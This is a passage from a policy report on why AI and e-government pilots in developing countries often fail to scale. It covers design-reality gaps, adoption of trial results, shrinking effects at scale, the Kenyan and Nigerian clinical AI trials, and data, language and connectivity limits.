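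| Dimension | What the design assumes | Normal conditions in the clinics | Gap during the pilot | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Symptoms, pulse and temperature for every patient | A paper register with names and diagnoses | 4 | 6 |
| Technology | Charged tablets and a daily connection | Power cuts and a weak signal | 2 | 5 |
| Processes | Nurses assess urgency on arrival | Nurses see patients in order of arrival | 4 | 7 |
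| Objectives and values | Nurses want help with referrals | They do, but they also want shorter queues | 4 | 4 |
| Staffing and skills | Five spare minutes per patient | One nurse for 70 patients a day | 2 | 7 |
| Management systems and structures | A district official supervises the tool | No official has this job | 3 | 8 |
| Other resources | Yearly money for hosting and repairs | No budget line | 1 | 9 |
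| **Total** | | | **20** | **46** |

The software is the same in both columns. The total more than doubles because the project had temporarily adapted the clinics to the design by adding assistants, spare batteries, a supervisor and money. A tool that might have partly failed during the pilot may well fail after it ends.

The ministry could name a responsible official and create a budget line, which might cut the management score from 8 to 3 and the money score from 9 to 4, bringing the total down to 36. The developers could also change the design so that nurses consult the tool only about patients they are unsure of. If this cut the scores for processes and staffing from 7 to 3 each, the total would fall to 28. But the tool would then miss any emergency that a nurse had wrongly felt sure about, so improving the fit might reduce the benefit.

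Adding up the scores has a flaw. A project with no money but no gap on the other six dimensions would score 10, and according to the bands it "may well succeed".

### Does the model predict failure?

Researchers have mostly used gap scores to describe failures after they happened. The Ghanaian telecentres scored 44.8 on average, in the "may well fail" band, but most of them had already closed, and people who know that a centre has closed will tend to see large gaps. The scores also barely varied. The eight local officials gave totals between 45 and 49, and the 11 managers between 42 and 47, even though some centres were open and others had shut. One manager of a closed centre gave a total of 45, almost exactly the managers' average. The officials and managers may all have been rating the programme as a whole, in which case their scores can't explain why three centres survived.

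In *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success*, Lessa, Negash and Belachew applied the model partway through a land records project in an Ethiopian city. Staff could find records more quickly, but officials sometimes bypassed the system for personal gain. The researchers found the most serious gaps in management, staffing, and objectives and values, and proposed an action plan to close them. This is a better use of the model because people could still act on the result, but it doesn't test the model's predictions. To do that, researchers would have to score many pilots at launch and check years later whether the high scorers had stopped more often, and nobody appears to have done so. Even that test would be hard for the model to fail, because its middle bands are worded so cautiously.

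Masiero argues in *The Origins of Failure* that Heeks's model identifies types of gap without tracing their root causes. The paper studies a computer system for ration cards, which poor households in the Indian state of Kerala use to buy subsidised food. Many people used the system, but it missed its objectives because its design did not match the food programme's purpose. *Assessment of E-Government Projects*, which considers large Indian systems, finds the model useful but inadequate for such complex projects. The model is probably best used as a checklist before a pilot starts, when there is still time to ask who will pay.

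### Copying the look of reform

*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) offers one root cause. It argues that weak agencies often adopt the visible features of successful ones, such as a new law, a special unit or a computer system, without gaining the ability to do the work. The book calls this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless animals that survive by looking like dangerous ones. Donors can see a new system more easily than an improved service, so an agency that installs a new system keeps its funding and faces less pressure to change. A donor-funded AI pilot would suit such an agency well, because it looks modern and costs the agency little.

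Ghana's telecentres had some of these features. The national plan gave each centre a nine-member steering committee, but most committees never formed, and the few that did barely functioned. The United Nations Development Programme's *Beneath the surface* (2026) describes a similar tendency among governments generally to focus on the "digital" part of digital transformation at the expense of the "transformation".

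Outsiders can cause the same result without anyone intending to deceive. Heeks writes that donors, consultants, technology vendors and Western-educated civil servants brought e-government designs into Africa. In the early 2000s, public-sector wages in Africa could be a tenth of Western ones or less, while computing could cost two to three times as much. A system that saved money in Europe by replacing clerks would therefore usually lose money in Africa. In *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, Heeks also warns about moving systems from private firms into government, and about designs that ignore people and politics. Because honest mistakes and deliberate mimicry can both leave computers unused, a failed system is weak evidence for the mimicry theory unless researchers also know what officials wanted from it.

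### What American cities did with their own trials

Some of the best evidence on what governments do after a trial comes from a rich country. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran from 2015 to 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a UK-based organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. The trials tested messages such as a simpler letter asking drivers to pay overdue fines. Conditions were about as favourable as pilots ever get, because the messages were cheap, city staff helped design them, and the partners dealt with political obstacles before the trial. On average, the new messages raised the share of people doing what the city wanted from 15% to about 17%.

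From March 2021 the researchers contacted every department involved and found that cities had gone on to use the tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%). The trial results made little difference to adoption. Cities adopted 30% of the messages with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those with no benefit or a negative effect. Adoption was higher for the third of trials with the largest effects (38%) than for the third with the smallest (17%), but with so few trials this could be chance. It was also higher where the city still employed the original staff contact (33%) than where the contact had left (19%). That fits the idea that pilots are less likely to continue when their champion leaves, but DellaVigna and colleagues note in a policy brief on the study that the difference was not statistically significant.

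By far the best predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending a version of the message before the trial. Cities adopted 14 of 21 changes to existing messages (67%), but only 6 of 52 new messages (12%). Staff already send an existing letter and the budget already covers it, so they only have to change the wording. For a new letter, somebody has to set up the mailing again, and cities that did not adopt one sent nothing at all. The cost of materials probably wasn't the main reason, since the results were similar for online messages. The pattern also held within individual cities, so differences in how well cities were run don't fully explain it.

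DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. The city employees they asked about what would help most rated priority from decision-makers above funding, staffing and training, and put stronger evidence near the bottom. Collins's self-described cynical explanation, in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, is that running trials is "cool" and the hard work of implementation is less attractive.

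The 27% figure shouldn't be applied directly to AI tools in Malawi. A clinic tool needs far more new staff and money than a letter, which suggests a lower adoption rate, but a ministry may take a medical trial more seriously than a test of wording, which could raise the rate. Adoption can be much higher where a central government can order it. Of the 633 policies with regional trials in a study of China by Wang and Yang, which DellaVigna and colleagues cite for comparison, 54% went national.

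The American cities did not choose well which messages to adopt. They failed to adopt 23 of the 33 messages with a statistically significant benefit, and they adopted four of the 16 that had no effect or a negative one. The researchers estimate that the cities got only a third of the improvement available from adopting every message that worked. Their record therefore doesn't support the defence of pilots as inexpensive tests, which implies that a low rate of scale-up could mean that governments are choosing well.

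The defence is stronger when a tool works but costs more than it is worth. A ministry short of nurses may be right to decline a chatbot that saves each nurse ten minutes a day. A pilot that worked only because foreign staff ran it also usefully shows that the ministry can't yet run the service alone. But the donor could have found this out more cheaply by asking beforehand who would take over. McCool and colleagues suggest that funders should perhaps require developers to work as closely with a service's eventual operators as with its designers.

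### Why AI projects stall before launch or purchase

AI projects seem to face mostly the same obstacles. From November 2025 to January 2026, the research organisation Rethink Priorities examined AI projects in low- and middle-income countries for the funder Coefficient Giving. Its researchers listed 60 barriers and sorted them into eight stages, from choosing a problem to sustaining a finished service. The barriers clustered at the design stage and at scaling. The team judged 15 of them the most serious, and thought that funders could address five of these by supporting the field as a whole:

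- missing local training data
- poor connections and equipment
- slow or unsuitable regulation
- users who cannot afford to pay
- a mismatch between what developers build and what officials need

The researchers classed only the lack of training data as specific to AI. The mismatch between developers and officials can stop a project before launch or purchase. Developers misunderstand the setting, and officials, who have no good framework for judging a tool's risks and benefits, may delay without ever rejecting it.

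Like the synthesis of e-government failures, this study lists kinds of barrier but does not measure how many projects each one stopped. The team interviewed only 13 experts and acknowledges that it may have missed the barriers that end projects completely, because it relied on organisations that had managed to launch something. It found few reliable remedies. Advice for policymakers looked promising over about five years, but it found no good evidence that such advice works.

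Rethink Priorities also estimates, very roughly, that philanthropists and aid agencies have committed US$302 million to this kind of AI work since 2017. They have favoured grants to individual projects over support for the field as a whole. Such funding would tend to produce many pilots but few officials able to choose among them.

Peter proposes a standard route from pilot to purchase, modelled on the one for medicines. A drug company knows which trials and approvals it needs, whereas the developer of a health chatbot may not know whether the health regulator or the communications authority is in charge. The route's nine stages include field tests, evidence of impact, regulatory approval, links to national data systems and a contract that a ministry could sign. Clear requirements would help developers plan and let a ministry reject a tool for stated reasons. But if the ministry has too few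 staff to review applications, projects could get stuck at any of the nine stages. Developers may also update an AI tool several times a year, whereas a medicine stays the same after approval.

The American trials suggest that, for some tools, it would be easier to add AI to something the ministry already runs. A triage feature in the record software nurses already use would come with a responsible department, a support team and a place in the working day, although somebody would still have to pay its running costs. For a stand-alone app, the ministry would have to create all three after the pilot ended.

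## Does a benefit found in a pilot survive at larger scale?

A benefit found in a pilot usually shrinks when the service grows, and sometimes disappears. Even if a ministry finds a budget for a successful pilot and an official to take responsibility for it, the benefit may be much smaller than the pilot results suggested.

Pilots tend to run where success is likely. Organisers pick districts they can reach and clinics whose managers want the tool, and staff who know researchers are watching may try harder than usual. A national service has to work in the other districts too, through government employees who never volunteered for it. In some fields, published benefits are also larger on average than the real ones, because researchers and journals prefer trials that worked.

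Growth can also overload other parts of a service. Suppose two clinics use an AI tool that spots diabetic eye disease, and together they refer ten patients a month to a hospital that can treat 40. If the ministry expands the program to 40 similar clinics, they refer 200 patients a month and 160 of them have to wait. The tool is as accurate as before, but the share of referred patients who get prompt treatment falls from 100% to 20%.

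The numbers above are invented, but the risk is real. *AI's Social Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, describes clinics in Bangladesh where AI eye screening raised the number of patients screened per day by 39.5%. In Rwanda, patients were 30.1% more likely to follow up a referral when AI graded their eye images immediately than when a person graded them later. Both changes send more people to eye specialists, and low-income countries have few specialists of any kind. The Bank warns of such bottlenecks and says very little is known about how AI tools affect whole systems.

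### Kenya's contract teachers

The best experiment on government delivery took place in Kenyan schools. Contract teachers work for lower pay than civil servants, on short contracts that schools can decline to renew. Trials run by non-profits had found that contract teachers raised test scores cheaply, and in 2009 Kenya's government announced plans to hire them. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested whether the benefit depended on who ran the programme. They randomly divided 192 government primary schools into three groups of 64. One group got a contract teacher through the government, another got one on an identical contract through the charity World Vision Kenya, and the third got no extra teacher.

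After 17 months, test scores in the charity's schools were 0.18 standard deviations higher than in schools with no extra teacher. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. In the government's schools the gain was 0.02, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

The gap between 0.18 and zero depends on a statistical adjustment for pupils' scores before the programme began, which were higher in the government's schools. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 for the charity and 0.12 for the government, too close to tell apart. Adjusting was reasonable because the team had watched the random draw and found no sign of tampering, so the difference in starting scores was probably due to chance. But the finding is less secure than the adjusted figures alone suggest.

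J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in its summary *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* that the government's teachers were in class 63% of the time, compared with 73% for the charity's teachers. Their pay arrived three months late, compared with two months for the charity's teachers, and fewer of their schools had a monitoring visit (85% against 96%). Of the problems with pay and monitoring, only late pay had a statistically significant link with smaller learning gains.

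Politics probably mattered as well. Four months into the trial, the ministry came under political pressure and hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide without waiting for results. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them and won. Teachers in the government's half of the trial were more likely to identify with the union and less likely to believe that keeping their jobs depended on performance. A charity employing 64 teachers would hardly have provoked that fight, so a small pilot could not have measured its effects.

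The experiment compares a charity with the government, each managing 64 schools, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of size alone. The charity also had an advantage because the partners chose the districts partly for being close to its offices. Some versions of the programme did well under the government. Where it hired centrally, paid a higher salary and trained parents' committees to oversee the teacher, scores rose by 0.53 standard deviations. Only four schools tried that combination, so the figure is very uncertain, but it suggests that a ministry may need a different design from a charity's. According to Bold and colleagues, the government did not adopt the most effective designs in its national programme.

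### Results across many programmes

A much larger collection of studies points the same way. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2019) draws on 635 evaluations of 20 types of development programme, from bed nets to job-linked pay. Compared with programmes run by other kinds of organisation, government programmes had effects 0.08 standard deviations smaller, and academic and non-profit programmes had effects 0.02 smaller, a gap of about 0.06 between the two groups. Adjusting for the number of people studied reduced this gap only slightly. The published version, Vivalt (2020), reaches the same conclusion. But this comparison isn't experimental, and governments may take on harder programmes.

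Knowing who ran a programme still leaves a lot of uncertainty. In the 2019 analysis, a forecaster using earlier studies of a typical programme would be right 67% of the time about whether the next study found a benefit or a harm, compared with 50% by guessing. Collins gives the published paper's figure as 61%.

Part of the variation comes from how much of a programme people receive. *Implementation Matters* combines eight trials or parts of trials of targeted instruction, which teaches children according to what they already know. The effects ranged from 0.07 to 0.78 standard deviations. Organisers delivered over 80% of the planned programme in some studies and only around 10% in others. A programme's average effect on its target group is roughly its effect on the people it reaches multiplied by the share it reaches. If a method raises scores by 0.7 standard deviations among pupils who get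 it, delivering it to 80% of them gives an average gain of 0.56, and delivering it to 10% gives 0.07. A weak national result can therefore come from a good method that few children received.

### When the original effect was too high

Sometimes an effect seems to shrink because the early estimates were too high. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) studies nudges, which are small changes to messages or choices, such as a simpler reminder letter. In trials from academic journals, the average nudge raised the share of people doing what the organisers wanted by 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, run by two teams working with American governments, the average increase was 1.4 points. One of those teams, the Behavioural Insights Team, was also the American cities' partner in the 73 message trials.

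The two government teams kept records of every trial, including the failures. The trials published in journals were a selection, and they were small. The typical academic trial had 484 people receiving each nudge, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials, and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. By the usual formulas, an estimate from such a trial must be at least about 4.4 points to be statistically significant (6.3 ÷ 2.8 × 1.96). If the true effect were 1.4 points, a trial would find a significant benefit only if it overestimated the effect at least threefold. In the working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) estimated that a trial without a significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published.

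The published paper attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Academic trials more often used face-to-face contact, for example, while governments relied on letters and emails. So most of the apparent loss arose because the 8.7-point estimate was too high to begin with. The 1.4-point gain was still worthwhile, since nudges cost almost nothing per person.

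Forecasters also overestimated the average effect in the government trials. Their median prediction was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. People who ran nudges for a living came much closer, with a median of 1.95.

The right discount for a pilot's result depends on the field, so this study doesn't justify dividing every result by six. The government teams weren't repeating the academics' nudges, and Vivalt's *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us* reports surprisingly little publication bias in development research, especially among randomised trials. The discount should probably be large where trials are small, results are new and the people reporting them helped to build the product, as in much AI research.

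### A language-model assistant in Kenya

AI Consult, the Nairobi decision-support tool, is a rare case of an AI pilot with a large follow-up trial. It checks a clinician's electronic notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reported the 16% reduction in diagnostic errors. Its writers included staff of Penda Health, which runs the clinics, and OpenAI, which supplies the model.

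Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better. From April to July 2025 they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the assistant. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The officers saw 9,691 patients, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

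Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the assistant and 2.0% in the group without it. Clinics were unevenly represented in the two groups, with one supplying 23% of the assistant group but only 9% of the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit, though it also found no sign of harm.

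The assistant clearly improved the records. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they approved of the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were each about 70% higher with the assistant. The World Bank summarises this as better documentation and better adherence to guidelines, such as those on drug choice and dosage. In the original paper, however, Agweyu and colleagues found no difference in correct antibiotic use or in mistaken prescriptions of malaria drugs, though few patients were in these groups. They also found no increase in diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure.

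One reason may be that clinicians ignored good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed only 20% in full and another 57% in part. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified in just 28% of cases.

The result doesn't rule out a useful effect. Treatment failures were rare, so even this large trial could easily miss a modest improvement, and two weeks is too short to see most benefits of controlling blood pressure. A few patients may also gain a great deal without changing the average. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had prompted a referral for a child who may need surgery and would otherwise have gone home. The trial used the older GPT-4o, so it may understate what a current model could do.

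### Good and bad advice in Nigeria

The Kenyan experts judged the quality of care from written notes, which can improve without the care improving. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found a way round this at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, one of 21 community health workers carried out an examination and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker revised it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and gave the actual treatment. Later the physician compared the worker's two plans without knowing which was which. (A software error spoiled the blinding in the first weeks, so these comparisons use about 450 patients.)

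The health workers said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. Slightly fewer of the revised plans left out a needed medicine, but the workers missed just as many diagnoses and ordered more tests of little use.

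The model made nearly four recommendations per patient. Its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Workers followed about a third of all the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. This casts serious doubt on the common assurance that a human will check the AI's advice, since a health worker who could reliably spot bad advice would need the tool less.

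Abaluck and colleagues also asked senior academic doctors to review the notes for 59 of the patients, chosen mainly because the treating physician had seen serious problems or a big change between the two plans. The academics judged that the model's help cut the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met the same patients put the reduction at 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The academics may have been right, since they had more training and gave more weight to the long-term dangers of high blood pressure, or they may have been responding to notes that only read better. The earlier Nairobi result also came from reviewers who had only the records, so it could have the same weakness.

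Even the physicians' view is an imperfect standard, because physicians make mistakes too. Nobody was treated according to the health workers' plans, so the study can't show how those plans would have affected patients. These clinics also had more staff than a typical public clinic in Nigeria. The model might be more useful where there is no physician, but there would be nobody to catch its errors.

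### AI tutoring

Results in education look better. The World Bank reports a synthesis of six randomised studies of AI tutoring, with 17 estimates from China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States. On average, 30 sessions raised learning by 0.12 standard deviations. The Bank equates this with at least 0.56 years of schooling, assuming that one standard deviation equals at least 4.7 years in low- and middle-income countries.

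The tutoring's effect of 0.12 is about what an ordinary education programme achieves, though describing it as half a year of schooling makes it sound more impressive. *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* (2020) puts the median effect on learning at 0.10 across hundreds of studies in low- and middle-income countries. The tutoring could still be excellent value if it is cheap.

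The average also combines very different programmes and countries. Ten of the 17 estimates come from the United States, and six of those concern a programme that alternates human tutors with computer practice. The three African estimates are well above average, at 0.36 in Ghana and 0.31 and 0.21 in Nigeria, but they come from only two studies. Both Turkish estimates are slightly negative. Pupils there who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse once they lost access to it than pupils who had never had it, though a version with safeguards largely avoided this.

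The Bank warns, citing DellaVigna and Linos, that findings from so few pilots may overstate the average effect. Most of these programmes also relied on teachers or trained staff to keep pupils on task, and a ministry would have to supply that supervision in every school. Peru's large school laptop programme went ahead without good evidence behind it and had poor results. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Harnessing AI for Good Requires a Systems Approach* says the organisation's evaluation of the US$180 million investment found null or negative effects on learning.

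### Deciding with 17 studies

A health ministry looking for better evidence won't find much. The World Bank describes a March 2026 literature search in which two researchers used GPT-5 to help screen more than 280,000 papers. They found 9,762 studies of AI-based health interventions. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and the intended health workers in a low-resource setting. Of these, 17 measured a causal effect on patients' health or on the quantity, quality or cost of care.

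The 17 studies are just 0.2% of the total, but that percentage overstates how neglected the question is, because only 22% of all the studies concerned support for frontline staff. The bigger problem is the absolute number, because 17 studies spread across different diseases, tools and countries will rarely include one that matches the decision a ministry has to make.

The Bank considers language models for frontline health care "not yet a priority". This seems right for a ministry whose clinics still use paper. It would have to buy computers, install a record system and train staff for a benefit that the best trial could not confirm. The calculation is different for a clinic network that already has electronic records. In the Kenyan trial the model cost about US$0.04 per patient, and the researchers' central estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. That would be US$8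 in model fees for each failure avoided. The true benefit may be zero, but at that price it could be sensible to keep using the tool while collecting better evidence.

A ministry considering a tool should ask whether its supporters measured outcomes for patients or pupils, or only use, satisfaction and the quality of records. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) warns that data on engagement and technical performance can't show whether people's lives improved, and suggests comparing AI with non-AI alternatives. In Kano, high satisfaction would have been very misleading. The ministry should also find out who delivered the pilot, and whether hospitals could treat the extra patients the tool would bring them.

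If the answers are encouraging, the ministry can introduce the tool in stages and choose at random which districts go first. Its own staff should run it, in ordinary districts as well as promising ones. This would test the service the country would get. A national rollout can also be large enough to detect effects that a pilot would miss. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 11,000 patients in each group, and more after allowing for differences between clinicians. That is over twice the size of the Kenyan trial, but a public health system could see that many patients in a few districts within months.

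## How do missing data, languages and connections limit wider use?

An AI service depends on records, devices and connections that its developers don't control, and on support for the local language. Many public offices in poorer countries lack at least one of these. Back-office tools suffer mostly from poor data. Front-end tools also need a model that handles the local language, staff and citizens with the right skills, and a phone or computer that can get online. A pilot team can supply all of this at a few sites, so a successful pilot may be weak evidence that the service would work elsewhere.

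### Six things a service needs

Suppose a ministry wants an AI service to warn nurses of dangerous pregnancies. A woman comes to a rural clinic and describes her symptoms, and the service analyzes them together with her earlier test results.

| What the service needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| A digitised record | Last month's high blood pressure is in a paper register, where the model can't use it |
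| A common identifier, such as a national ID number | The clinic can't reliably match her to the hospital's record, or confuses her with someone of the same name |
| Permission to share data | The hospital has her results but may not send them |
| A model that works in her language | The model misunderstands a symptom, or the nurse has to translate |
| A device | The nurse has no way to enter the symptoms |
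| A connection | The advice arrives late or not at all |

If each of the six works for 90% of patients, and the failures are unrelated, all six work for only 53% (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). In practice the failures probably cluster, because a clinic without reliable electricity is also likely to have paper records and a poor signal. More than 53% of patients would then get the full service, but mostly the same people would miss out each time.

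Governments can meet some of these needs for many services at once through digital public infrastructure, meaning shared national systems for identity, payments and data exchange. Examples are India's Aadhaar identity system, Brazil's Pix payments and Estonia's X-Road, which lets agencies exchange data. The World Bank's World Development Report 2026 finds that lower-income governments are less likely than richer ones to use such systems in their AI projects.

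A national reporting system provides only some of the data that AI needs. In May 2026 Cambodia launched a new one, built on DHIS2, in all 25 provinces. Lorn, Chhon and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare in Cambodia*, call it an important foundation but warn that it does not make the country ready for AI. Reports of how many cases each clinic treated can help a ministry forecast demand for medicines, but advice about an individual patient requires that patient's records over time, and Cambodia is still developing electronic medical records. Joseph describes a related problem in Kenya, South Africa and Rwanda, where AI pilots often connect to the database of a single programme, such as HIV or tuberculosis, and then can't move to other departments.

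Permission can be an obstacle even when the data are online. *KinyaMed* (2026) is a collection of patient statements in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. It excluded two existing collections of Kinyarwanda news text because one had a licence that ruled out commercial use and the other had no stated licence. Governments have the same problem with more sensitive data. Agencies that negotiate each data exchange separately will struggle to support a national service, which is why India has a standard way for people to grant and withdraw consent. Some laws also restrict where data may be kept. Ukraine barred government data from the cloud until 2022, when its parliament reversed the rule and more than 100 state registries moved to foreign providers.

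### What governments report

The broadest evidence on these obstacles comes from a World Bank survey for the same report. The Bank sent questionnaires to authorities in 129 economies. Officials in 60 completed at least one part, and those in 57 answered the core module, which was meant for the national digital agency or its equivalent. The 57 were 12 low-income, 12 lower-middle-income, 16 upper-middle-income and 17 high-income economies.

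For front-end use, the leading obstacles were a lack of skills among citizens and frontline workers, weak AI support for local languages, and poor connections. More than three-quarters of the low- and lower-middle-income respondents considered local languages an important barrier. For back-office use, the most common obstacle was data quality and availability, followed by a shortage of people able to design and develop AI systems. This difference makes sense because a dozen analysts in a capital city usually have computers and a connection but depend on records from every district.

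The ranking is plausible, but the survey is a weak basis for precise numbers. Fewer than half of the economies answered, and governments with an active digital agency were probably more likely to do so. Only 24 respondents were in the two lower income groups, so one government could change their combined result by about four percentage points. The answers are also officials' opinions. A digital agency may know little about conditions in rural clinics, and its staff may find it easier to blame poor data than poor leadership. The survey also cannot show that removing the top obstacle would lead to wider use, since the next one might be just as limiting.

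Rethink Priorities also listed missing training data and poor connections among the most serious barriers. Rich governments have some of the same problems. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, 30 of 36 member countries have an institution responsible for AI in the public sector, yet data governance, infrastructure and skills remain uneven.

### Why records can mislead a model

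Digitising more records doesn't solve the problem of missing data if the records leave people out. A model trained on administrative data reflects what officials wrote down, which depends on who visited the office and how carefully staff filled in the form.

Two districts might each have 1,000 malaria cases in a month, with clinics recording 800 in the first and 200 in the second. A model trained on these records would predict four times as many cases in the first district. If the health ministry followed that forecast, it would send four-fifths of the medicine there. Clinics in the second district would run out, patients would stop coming, and the next month's records would show even fewer cases. Models are usually tested against records held back from training, but that would not reveal the mistake because those records have the same gap. To find it, someone would have to test a random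 sample of households in both districts for malaria.

The numbers are invented, but reporting can vary widely between districts, as it did with mTrac in Uganda. The World Bank gives an example from criminal justice, where agencies often use arrests to measure crime. Arrests depend partly on where police patrol, so a model trained on them can keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate.

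Records can also be wrong about the people they include. Karoui, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying clinical skill gaps of healthcare workers*, analysed 20,085 children's consultations at 16 Rwandan health centres that used a digital decision tool. The tool guides staff through an examination and gives advice based on the symptoms and signs they enter. The researchers looked for patterns suggesting that staff lacked the skill to find some of these symptoms and signs. If a nurse fails to notice that a child is struggling to breathe, the tool will give advice for a healthier child. Any model later trained on those records would also underestimate how common breathing trouble is.

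AI is making it much cheaper to convert paper into data, but a cheap and accurate copy of an incomplete register is still incomplete.

### Finding poor households in Togo and Bangladesh

Some governments have tried to work around weak records by using other data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo wanted to send emergency cash to poor people but had no national register of them. Researchers surveyed a sample of people about their living standards, then trained a model to estimate poverty from phone records and satellite images. The government's Novissi programme used the model's scores to choose recipients and paid them by mobile money.

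*Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) found that targeting aid with machine learning and phone data made 4–21% fewer exclusion errors (poor people left out) than the geographic methods Togo was considering, but would have made 9–35% more than methods that rely on a full register of households.

A later test in Bangladesh was more disappointing. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) studied a cash programme for the poorest 21% of about 106,000 households. They visited 5,000 households to measure consumption, then used the answers to train two models. One predicted poverty from household assets, such as furniture or livestock, and the other from more than 1,500 features of household members' phone use. The phone model would have found 32% of the poor households, compared with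 52% for the asset model and 21% for random selection.

Phone use in Bangladesh was only weakly related to poverty. Some poor households had no SIM card, others changed numbers often, and the researchers could not link 6% of households to any phone records. Only 45% of households thought the method was fair.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both countries, phone data did better than a crude method and worse than detailed information about each household. Togo had only crude methods and needed to act within weeks, so phone data were a sensible choice. The case for phone data is weaker where a government has time to visit households, though visits are expensive. By a rough calculation that assumes phone data were free, the Bangladeshi asset survey would have had to cost about 38% of the programme's budget before the phone method delivered more money to poor households (0.52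 × 0.62 ≈ 0.32). In both countries, the researchers first needed an accurate household survey to train the model, so phone data reduced fieldwork but did not eliminate it.

### How well models handle local languages

The common view that most AI models don't understand local languages is now too pessimistic, at least for typed questions. The summary of *Why AI can't transform classrooms until it learns local languages* (Edwards, 2025) states this view. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) asked Rwandan community health workers to write down typical cases. Nurses rejected the poor ones, linguists translated the rest into English, and both clinicians and language models answered them.

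On 105 questions in Kinyarwanda, one of the five models, Meditron, produced unusable answers. The other four scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English, but Rutunda and colleagues still rated them above the local clinicians. The drop is small compared with the average English scores of one of the models, Gemini-2, which ranged from 4.32 to 4.63 depending on the health topic. These models are all old now, so typed Kinyarwanda is probably even less of an obstacle today.

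Speech is harder to process than text, and many patients and health workers would rather speak than type. Processing it can take several steps, as in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the plan for another Rwandan study. Community health workers record their consultations on their phones, and the recordings go to a server for transcription. An AI tool translates the transcripts into English, and a language model then suggests diagnoses and a plan for the patient. PATH, a health non-profit involved in the study, calls this a "silent" trial in *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* because the model's advice doesn't affect patients' care.

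A mistake at any of these steps carries through to the end. If the transcript records a three-week cough as a three-day one, the model may miss possible tuberculosis. The doctors who judge the model's advice in the study also work from the transcript, so they might miss the mistake too. A comparison made with the patient in the room, like the one in the Kano clinics in Nigeria, would be more likely to catch it.

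*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024) reports transcription and translation errors in a service for patients at Sankara Eye Hospital in India, and notes that few people used voice messages. The researchers suggest letting people correct a transcript of what they said, though that won't help someone who can't read. Clinic shorthand can also cause errors. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics and found invented information in 3.4% of them, most often a wrongly expanded acronym or drug name. The model's treatment advice still agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases.

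Better speech tools need recordings of ordinary people, which are scarce. According to *KinyaMed*, the best existing Kinyarwanda source consists of real questions from health workers to clinicians, but patients talk differently. Companies have little commercial reason to collect such material for small languages, so governments may have to do it. India's BHASHINI project offers more than 350 models for speech recognition, translation and reading text aloud in 22 languages, and any agency can build on them.

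### Dark rooms and slow connections in Thailand

The best-known case of an accurate model working less well in ordinary clinics comes from Thailand. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina performed about as well as specialists in laboratory tests. Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use it at 11 clinics in 2018 and 2019 (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, 2020). The system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and nurses had little time to retake photographs. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy.

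Clinics also had to upload the photographs over the internet, which could take more than a minute per image. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from about 200 to 100.

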